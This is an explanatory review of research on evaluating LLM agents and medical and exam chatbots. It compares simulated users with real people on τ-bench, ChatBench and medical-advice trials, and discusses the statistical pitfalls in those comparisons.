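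Tests of other kinds of conversation mostly find smaller losses. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), ten LLMs answered factual questions from memory, and splitting the questions over several turns lowered their average score by 17%. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents on a request and two follow-ups that depended on it. Scores were 2 to 16 points lower on the second follow-up than on the opening request, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at both stages, fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. Part of the drop may come from the grading, because the LLM that judged the follow-ups didn't see what the agent had looked up earlier. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer chats than in a single turn.

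*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models to respond to instructions split over several turns as they already did to complete ones. This closed most of the performance gap between the two, including on two kinds of task that weren't in the training. But both the training and the test used requests that researchers had split up, so the result doesn't show how much the models would improve with people who work out what they want as they talk.

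## Simulated customers compared with people on the same tasks

Many current tests of customer-service agents use an LLM to play the user, as Laban and colleagues did. If simulated customers are easier or harder to serve than people, the scores from these tests will be misleading. Two groups of researchers have measured the difference by giving people the simulated customer's instructions from τ-bench, a widely used test.

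### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task begins with instructions for a customer. In one, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. Davis is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The test then runs as follows:

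1. An LLM plays Davis and writes the first message. The agent can't see the instructions.
2. The agent replies, or uses one of 15 tools to look up or change records in the shop's database. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its use of the tools.
3. The agent has to follow the shop's written policy. Customers may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose.
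4. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. Here the only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to Davis's credit card. The program also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. This makes scoring quick and objective, but it requires every task to have exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't say which card to refund, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and the program would fail conversations that the agent had handled correctly. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the instructions until they found no more ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. They acknowledge that an agent can also pass despite breaking the shop's policy, for example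 by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm.

### The same tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, then did the same tasks with 31 LLMs as the customer.

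The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose LLMs playing customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. It did worse than it did with people when the customer was one of four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models had trouble following complicated instructions.

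They also built an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles people, which averages six scores out of 100. Four compare behaviour: style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares answers to a survey after the conversation.

The behaviour scores come from counting features of the messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulated customer and H for people, the similarity is

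100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H).

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, so the similarity is 100 × 2 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0 ≈ 7. Polite phrases appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, so the similarity is about 48.

Groups of people also behave differently from one another, so Zhou and colleagues compared the three groups to find a realistic maximum for simulated customers. The table shows this maximum beside the result for the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1.

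| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average (the index) | 76.0 | 92.7 |

About two thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from communication style and survey answers. On the agent's success, which matters most to someone reading a benchmark score, DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly as close to people as the groups of people were to one another, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fully as close, although its index was only 60.3. So the index is a poor guide to which simulated customer will give the most accurate success rate.

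More capable models weren't reliably more like people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. We therefore can't assume that simulated customers will become realistic as LLMs improve.

### How simulated customers behave differently

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the details in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o needed three.

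In an airline task, the customer had a trip from New York to Chicago in mind. The agent told GPT-4o, which was playing the customer, that one of the reservation numbers was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway. The human participant with the same task refused to confirm the changes and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. Their measure of reactions to errors is also rough, because it counts certain words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

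They conclude that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode", because these customers cooperate, provide information early and rarely push back. This is plausible, but the study didn't change these behaviours one at a time to see which of them raised the agent's success. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) provides some evidence against early information being a cause. When a simulated customer volunteered information before the agent asked for it, the agent's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower on average than in other conversations, though the direction of the difference varied between simulators and tasks. Early information did save the agent some work, since successful conversations with it involved about one fewer tool call.

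### When people and the database disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They were no less likely to judge a conversation successful if it had failed the official check (70.6%) than if it had passed (about 67%). They judged the other 33% of passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some of this disagreement is easy to explain. An agent that correctly refuses a request under the shop's policy passes the check, but the customer leaves without what they asked for. The check can also reject an acceptable solution that its designers didn't foresee. Later audits have also found faults in some of the tasks.

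The participants could also be wrong about whether the agent had succeeded, since they didn't see the final database and would never receive the orders. Neither their judgments nor τ-bench's rule is reliable enough to show how often the agent really succeeded, so the figures of 63.6% and 77.8% measure only success under that rule, which is loosely related to customer satisfaction.

Having the simulated customer rate the agent doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on seeming human and being worth using again, but slightly lower on completing the task.

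### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

An obvious remedy is to tell the LLM to act more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The table gives the share of messages with each feature.

| Feature | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
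|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Clarifying question | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness and clarifying questions got closer to the human figures, but the other features got further away. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More importantly, the average gap between the agent's success rate with GPT-5-mini and its success rate with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

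*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had more success with an automated search. An LLM repeatedly rewrote a program that generates instructions for simulated customers, and the search favoured versions whose conversations resembled the 495 that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The resulting instructions were concrete, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one of the agent's questions at a time. On shop tasks, the average of the four behaviour scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. Asking an LLM to invent ten personalities for each task raised the average only to 37.2.

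Human judges who didn't know which customers were real labeled the new simulated customers human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for actual people and 46.5% for the standard simulated customer. This is good evidence that an LLM can write like a customer, but it doesn't show that an agent would succeed as often with the new simulated customers as with people. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that simulated customers who resemble people don't always produce accurate success rates.

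The same paper reports a trial with people, but it tested a different use of the new simulated customers, training agents. In 239 chats with 36 participants, an agent whose training included conversations with the new customers succeeded 36.4% of the time, against 29.5% for an agent trained only with the standard customer. If each agent had about half the chats, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the raw gain could be due to chance. An analysis that compared the two agents within each task favoured the new training more strongly.

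### A comparison sorted by difficulty

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first checked how much a score depends on which LLM plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of 9 points. Each customer had only three runs, so chance may account for some of that spread. But Jain and Sandhu found a spread of 15 points when seven LLMs played the customer for a GPT-5.5 agent, so scores from tests with different simulated customers aren't safe to compare.

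To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They grouped the tasks by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five, and chose three tasks from each group. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these 18 tasks with the same agent. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions so that these wouldn't influence how people wrote.

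The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The simulated figure was 50%, but only because the researchers had picked equal numbers of tasks with success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. To see whether the simulated results were right at each level, they calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars mean that the direction of the gap doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of measure for the fifth part of their index.

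The two largest gaps were at the 0% and 60% levels, where success with people was 30.8% and 39.0%. If both levels have equal weight, the calibration error for the two is

0.5 × |30.8 − 0| + 0.5 × |39.0 − 60| = 15.4 + 10.5 = 25.9 points.

Averaging the results would hide most of this error. Across the two levels, average success was 30% with simulated customers and 34.9% with people. The difference was less than 5 points because the simulated customers understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on the others, so the errors partly cancelled out. The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

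### Why one study found inflation and the other found errors in both directions

Zhou and colleagues report that simulated customers overestimate an agent's success, while Seshadri and colleagues report overestimates on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates on the hardest. The studies used different agents. Zhou and colleagues used all of τ-bench, while Seshadri and colleagues used 18 shop tasks, with equal numbers from each difficulty level. The hardest tasks, where the underestimates occurred, therefore had more influence on the results than they would have had in the whole set, where the agent usually succeeded.

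The results are also more alike than they seem. In both studies, overall success was higher with simulated customers than with people in the United States. In the second study, the underestimates seem to come almost entirely from the 0% level. If all six levels have equal weight, the published averages imply that success with people at the four levels other than 0% and 60% averaged about 10 points below the simulated rate. The calibration error for those four levels is also about 10 points, so the simulations can hardly have underestimated success there.

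At the 0% level, the simulated success rate can't be too high, so any error has to be an underestimate. The way Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks makes such errors likely even if people and simulated customers are equally easy to serve. The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again. If an agent succeeds on a task 10% of the time, it will fail five times in a row in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases, and the task will then go into the 0% level. When people try the task, the agent's success rate will probably rise towards 10%. The reverse happens at the 100% level.

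We can roughly estimate how much of these gaps chance explains. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks that fail all five times have an average true rate of 1/7, or about 14%. Chance would then explain nearly half of the 30.8-point gap at the lowest level. Tasks that succeed three times in five would average 4/7, or about 57%, so chance would explain very little of the 21-point gap at the 60% level. The overestimate at the 60% level is therefore better evidence of a real difference between people and simulated customers, though it rests on only three tasks.

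Another result suggests that five runs are too few to sort tasks reliably. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another level. They attribute this to the change of prompt, but a task with a true success rate of 50% would move about three quarters of the time even with the same prompt. The researchers could have avoided the problem by sorting the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing a new set with people.

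### Differences between groups of people

The American participants were either White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was largest among people aged 55 or over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English.

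The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, largely because the agent succeeded less often with the second group. The simulated success rates were the same for both groups and mostly too high, so they were further off for the group with the lower actual success rate.

The study doesn't establish that dialect caused the failures. The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their everyday English and didn't test whether the agent misunderstood particular expressions. Race and dialect were also correlated in the sample, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, a company that tested this agent only with simulated customers wouldn't have learned that it worked much worse for some of its intended users.

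Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, compared with 49.2% for American speakers of Standard American English. These differences could be due to chance. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country reduced the calibration error by about 8 points for India, increased it by almost 9 for Kenya and made little difference for Nigeria.

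### People who were also playing a part

The people in these two studies were following written instructions, like the recruited callers in Pittsburgh, and had no parcel or flight of their own to return or change. Some of the instructions were complicated. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and has placed an order for more than $1,160. The customer wants to split the payment between two cards. If that isn't possible, they want to cancel the most expensive item. If that isn't possible either, they want to switch every item to its cheapest version, and as a last resort to cancel the whole order.

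A participant who forgets one of these steps may fail the task even if the agent does everything they ask. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who was at fault. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. So the causes of failure differ even when the success rates are close, and a developer who studied only the simulated failures would see too few of the misunderstandings that people cause.

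Some of these misunderstandings may come from the role-play. Real customers who are short of money on a card don't have to remember what they want from a sheet of instructions. But they may be distracted, lack the order number, or want something no task designer thought of. Role-play could make people seem harder or easier to serve than real customers are. In Pittsburgh, recruited callers succeeded more often than the public did. If the same is true of typed customer service, simulated scores exceed the success rate with real customers by even more than these studies suggest.

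Zhou and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having an LLM screen out conversations in which the participant had played the part badly. The LLM agreed with one of the researchers on 43 of 51 conversations, so some poor role-play probably remained. Their chat window also showed participants some of the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which the simulated customers never saw. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead gave its human participants the facts of the task piece by piece during the conversation, along with suggestions they could ignore. This should make it harder for participants to copy the instructions into their first message, but they are still acting out an invented need.

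### The case for simulated users

Simulated users are far cheaper than people. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with a paid participant cost $5.33 or $6.50, depending on the task, while one with the best kind of simulated user cost about 10 cents. By 2026, Jain and Sandhu could run a fairly reliable simulated customer for less than 2 cents per conversation. A developer who changes an agent every day can't recruit hundreds of people to test each change.

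Because a simulated customer can repeat the same request, Yao and colleagues could also measure consistency. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of shop conversations, but its chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row was below 25%. A test with people would need eight different participants to play each customer, and differences between them would be hard to separate from the agent's inconsistency.

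The two comparisons on τ-bench don't show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. *SimulatorArena* does test rankings. Dou and colleagues had 107 paid workers hold 909 conversations with nine LLMs to get help with a mathematics problem or with writing a document, such as an email or a blog post. The workers chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

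The researchers compared simulated and human ratings, averaged for each of 27 combinations, such as one LLM on problems of one difficulty level. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also got a profile of each user, with details such as their message length and how they gave feedback.

This is encouraging for developers who want to compare assistants, but the correlations might be lower for users without recorded conversations, because the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulated users were supposed to predict. If hard problems lower every assistant's ratings, that alone would produce some agreement. In the writing task, people also gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones. Simulated users may therefore reach a correlation of 0.70 by spotting poor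 assistants, even if they cannot choose between two good ones.

*UserProxyBench* checks whether simulated users follow the test's instructions, a narrower aim than checking whether they resemble people. For each of 375 tasks, an LLM turned the simulated user's instructions into a short list of rules, such as not revealing details before the agent asks. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulated user follows every rule. The simulated user broke at least one rule in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

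The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information too early. Departing from the goal was rarer but did far more harm, lowering the agent's success by about 51 points on average. In another kind of fault, a simulated phone customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. A developer can fix or discard conversations like these without knowing anything about real customers, so that the agent's score depends less on the simulator's mistakes. But a simulated customer that followed every rule could still be unrealistic, since plenty of people give their name before anyone asks. The same kind of LLM wrote the rules and judged whether simulated customers had followed them, and so far one researcher has checked only a small sample of its decisions.

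Other benchmarks now include similar checks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a manual check of 312 replies from its simulated user, of which only four were wrong. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modelled on τ-bench, chose its simulated user after an LLM checked for errors serious enough to change the result.

The case for simulated users is stronger when the purpose is to find faults. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different failures a simulated user brings out in an agent. If an agent cancels the wrong exam booking, the developer learns something useful, however unusual the simulated user was. Mook made a similar argument about laboratory experiments that show what can happen.

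It is harder to tell whether a simulated user is good enough for comparing agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or telling it to approve broken work. The quality checks from *SimulatorArena*, *VISTA* and a third project each detected only five or six of the ten faults. The team's own checks detected all of them, though the same people had designed both the checks and the faults. Resemblance to real users was misleading in one case, because the normal simulated user wrote more messages than real users did, and cutting its conversations short made them look more realistic.

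The team then compared six simulated users with records of real sessions. The one from *SimulatorArena* produced the ranking of agents closest to the ranking based on real users' reactions, but a different one behaved most like the real users. A developer therefore has to decide whether accurate rankings or realistic behavior matters more before choosing a simulated user.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, who ran the larger τ-bench study, also recommend keeping simulated customers for broad comparisons of agents. They suggest that researchers then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. They add that results for shops and airlines may not apply to other settings, such as medical conversations, and that each setting needs its own comparison with people.

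## Trials of people using chatbots for medical and exam questions

Researchers can check a shop's database to see whether an agent handled a return correctly. When someone asks a chatbot about a headache, researchers have to score the person's conclusion about what to do as well as the model's reply, because the person can miss a correct answer. Two large experiments did this by giving people and models the same questions, one using medical cases and the other exam questions.

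### Ten medical cases

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine having the symptoms in a written case. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cases also included irrelevant details, such as the subject of the student's degree, so participants had to decide what to mention.

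Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions for each case, and a participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants did up to two cases each, which produced 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

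| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full case named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model with the full case chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

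### Where the right answers were lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full case and about 69% of the time in conversation, a drop of 26 points. Participants named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in conversation, so more than half of the total drop came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

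Participants in the trial named a relevant condition in roughly 35% of cases, while the chatbots mentioned one about twice as often. Some accounts of the trial miss this difference. In a BMJ column, *AI medical chatbots*, Salisbury (2026) writes that chatbots talking to real people reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases, and compares the result to a drug that works in a test tube but not in patients.

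The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists, which made it difficult for participants to choose correctly. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the lists, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The research team wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants didn't always notice or remember the right condition when they wrote their answer.

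The scoring rule probably exaggerates the loss. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, but most participants named only one or two. If the right answer is meningitis, a chatbot that says "this could be a migraine or meningitis" gets the point, while a person who reads that and writes down only "migraine" does not.

The choice of care doesn't have this problem, because everyone had to pick one of five options. Given the full case, the models averaged 56.3%, about 12 points more than the best group of participants. The gap was more than 20 points for GPT-4o, but for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. The models' own advice was also far from reliable, despite the 94.9%.

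An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* calls the comparison between models alone and models with users somewhat misleading, because people experienced with LLMs probably wrote the queries for the models alone. Patients do not describe an illness as a doctor would write it up for a test. The 94.9% is better understood as what the models could do with complete information than as a level ordinary users should be able to reach.

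### Chatbots against people's usual sources

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did (odds of 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88, and 0.88 ÷ 1.88 ≈ 47%). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives a rate of more than 40% for people who used search tools. The same scoring rule applied to both groups, so the length of the models' lists can't explain the difference.

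The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct care. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 answers per group, the standard error of a difference is about 3 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

The trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* supports the conclusion on the research group's page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot, but only for naming conditions. It does not support that conclusion for deciding where to go for help. That decision probably matters more to a patient's safety, since someone who wrongly suspects meningitis but goes to hospital will still see a doctor.

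The trial ran from August to October 2024, when AI-written summaries were still uncommon in search results. A control group today would often be reading an LLM's answer too. The researchers also decided who used a chatbot, whereas people outside a trial choose for themselves, and those who turn to one for medical advice may be better at using it than the average participant.

### Thirty conversations read closely

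To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The sample is small, so the true share of incomplete first messages could easily be a third or two thirds, but they clearly aren't rare.

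The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In another two, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling part of an American phone number and also the Australian emergency line, though all the participants lived in the UK. In the kidney stone case, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant steered it to the right conclusion.

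In the two conversations that have attracted the most attention, participants told GPT-4o about the student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that sudden onset is a sign of a very serious condition, and discusses whether it is unfair to blame a chatbot that didn't have all the information.

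Even without the missing word, the stiff neck was a danger sign, as StatsChat notes, and a doctor who heard about it would have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the participant without asking. A test that supplies the complete case can't reveal this fault, for the same reason that single-message tests missed the errors that appeared when Laban and colleagues split instructions across messages.

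*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the trial as evidence against letting LLMs triage patients with little or no help from a clinician, and argues that these models do not lack knowledge. The incomplete messages support that concern, but the 34.5% figure doesn't measure it, because a system that triaged patients by itself would act on its own conclusion, regardless of which suggestions the patient remembered.

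### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues ran a trial with 1,298 people and checked whether exam questions or simulated patients would have predicted its results. A developer who can't afford a trial of that size would probably use one of these instead.

For the exam, the researchers took 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases. They compared each model's score on the questions for a case with the success rate of participants who used that model for the same case. The exam score was higher than the participants' success rate in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

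The mismatch in level is convincing, but the lack of correlation is less so because some cases had very few matching questions. There were ten on bleeding around the brain and six on tinnitus, so a single answer could change a model's tinnitus score by 17 percentage points. Random error of that size would hide a moderate correlation.

Buyers usually want to know which model is best, but three models are too few to answer that, and their order changed with the measure. Llama 3 did best at naming conditions from the full case, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named the most in their final answers. The differences in the last two measures are small enough that chance could have produced the order.

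GPT-4o played the simulated patients. It received a case and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words and invent no symptoms. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of case and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients did far better than people, especially at naming conditions. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or none did, so running a simulation ten times gave hardly more information than running it once.

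Bean and colleagues then fitted a line for each model to see whether cases that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two cases in the simulation went with a 10-point difference among people. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which show no positive relationship. The slopes for choosing care were between 0.20 and 0.33. Each line was fitted to only ten cases, so the margins of error are wide, but none extends above 0.62.

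This is a worse result than the simulated customers produced, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A customer in τ-bench has to pass on facts and follow instructions, which LLMs do well. In the medical trial, much of the loss occurred when people had to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe. A simulated patient that runs on an LLM uses the LLM's medical knowledge to make that decision, even when instructed not to. However, the researchers tried only one simulated patient, with a short prompt, and a better one might have produced a better result.

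### Exam questions turned into conversations

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran a similar comparison with far more questions. The 396 questions came from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgments. In one, a number has been rounded to the nearest hundred to give 500, and participants must pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. (It is 559, which rounds to 600.) Participants answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They could ask the chatbot anything they liked, and earned $5 for taking part plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The published dataset contains 7,336 conversations, but the main analysis uses only those from the 650 participants in the final study.

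How well a model's score predicted its users' scores depended on how the researchers tested the model. Leaderboards often make a model reply with just the letter of an answer, and scores from that method differed from users' scores by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, as a chatbot would, the average error fell to 10 points. So about half of the apparent gap between benchmark and users came from the unnatural letter-only format, not from how people behave. GPT-4o scored only 48% on high-school mathematics on one leaderboard that used this format, presumably because it had no room to work anything out.

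The remaining 10 points combine drops in accuracy on some questions with gains on others. With GPT-4o, accuracy was lower with users than without them on 57% of questions and higher on 15%. With Llama, the split was nearly even, at 39% lower and 44% higher, because people caught some of its more frequent mistakes. This also narrowed GPT-4o's lead from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 with people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 with people who had first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o still ranked first, but a company choosing between the two might decide that a 5-point lead isn't worth the price of a much larger model.

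On individual questions, a model's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted its accuracy with users. The correlation was about 0.45, far below the 0.88 to 0.94 that even a perfect predictor would have reached given the limited number of participants per question.

Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. The correct answer appeared in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, usually after the participant had asked a related but different question or left out a number. For example, a person might ask which numbers round to 500 without listing the options. In the medical trial, about half of the failures came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The difference makes sense because a participant with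 a multiple-choice question only has to match the chatbot's answer to one of the options, while the medical participants had to choose among several suggestions, most of them wrong.

Chang and colleagues then tested simulated users. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and people's actual accuracy on questions the researchers set aside.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
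|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user from an earlier project | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| New simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| New simulated user, after training on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, simulated users predicted people's results no better than asking the model the question directly, and for Llama they did clearly worse. As in the medical trial, they made too few of the mistakes people make. Training on participants' conversations helped, but the researchers tested the trained version only on questions in the same subjects and with the same two models. Anyone using it for a new model or kind of task would have to check it against people again.

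### People acting out a problem

Participants in both experiments worked on assigned problems rather than their own. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when someone else has chosen the question. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their written cases left out the stress and urgency that real symptoms cause, which may also change how people behave.

It is hard to know whether using paid participants and written cases made the medical results better or worse than they would be with real patients. The participants had every relevant fact in writing and were not in pain. A real patient might forget to mention something important or be too frightened to read a long reply. On the other hand, participants received a flat £2.25 even if they stopped early, while a patient has more reason to keep asking. Patients can also answer questions that a written case doesn't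 cover, such as whether the pain gets worse after a meal. The Pittsburgh bus line calls are of little help here, because the system asked callers for all the information it needed.

The models are also out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would also do better. Later studies have tested newer models, and most report good results.

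### Patients with their own symptoms

The largest of these studies tested one of the trial's explanations. If chatbots fail because people leave things out, a chatbot that asks more questions should do better. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered Fitbit users in the United States a chat about symptoms they actually had, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers, all at Google, randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots did. Two asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own questions over several turns. Each version finished with a list of possible diagnoses.

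The researchers scored the lists using the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other health professional. A list counted as correct if the diagnosis was among its top five. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each was also more accurate individually. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

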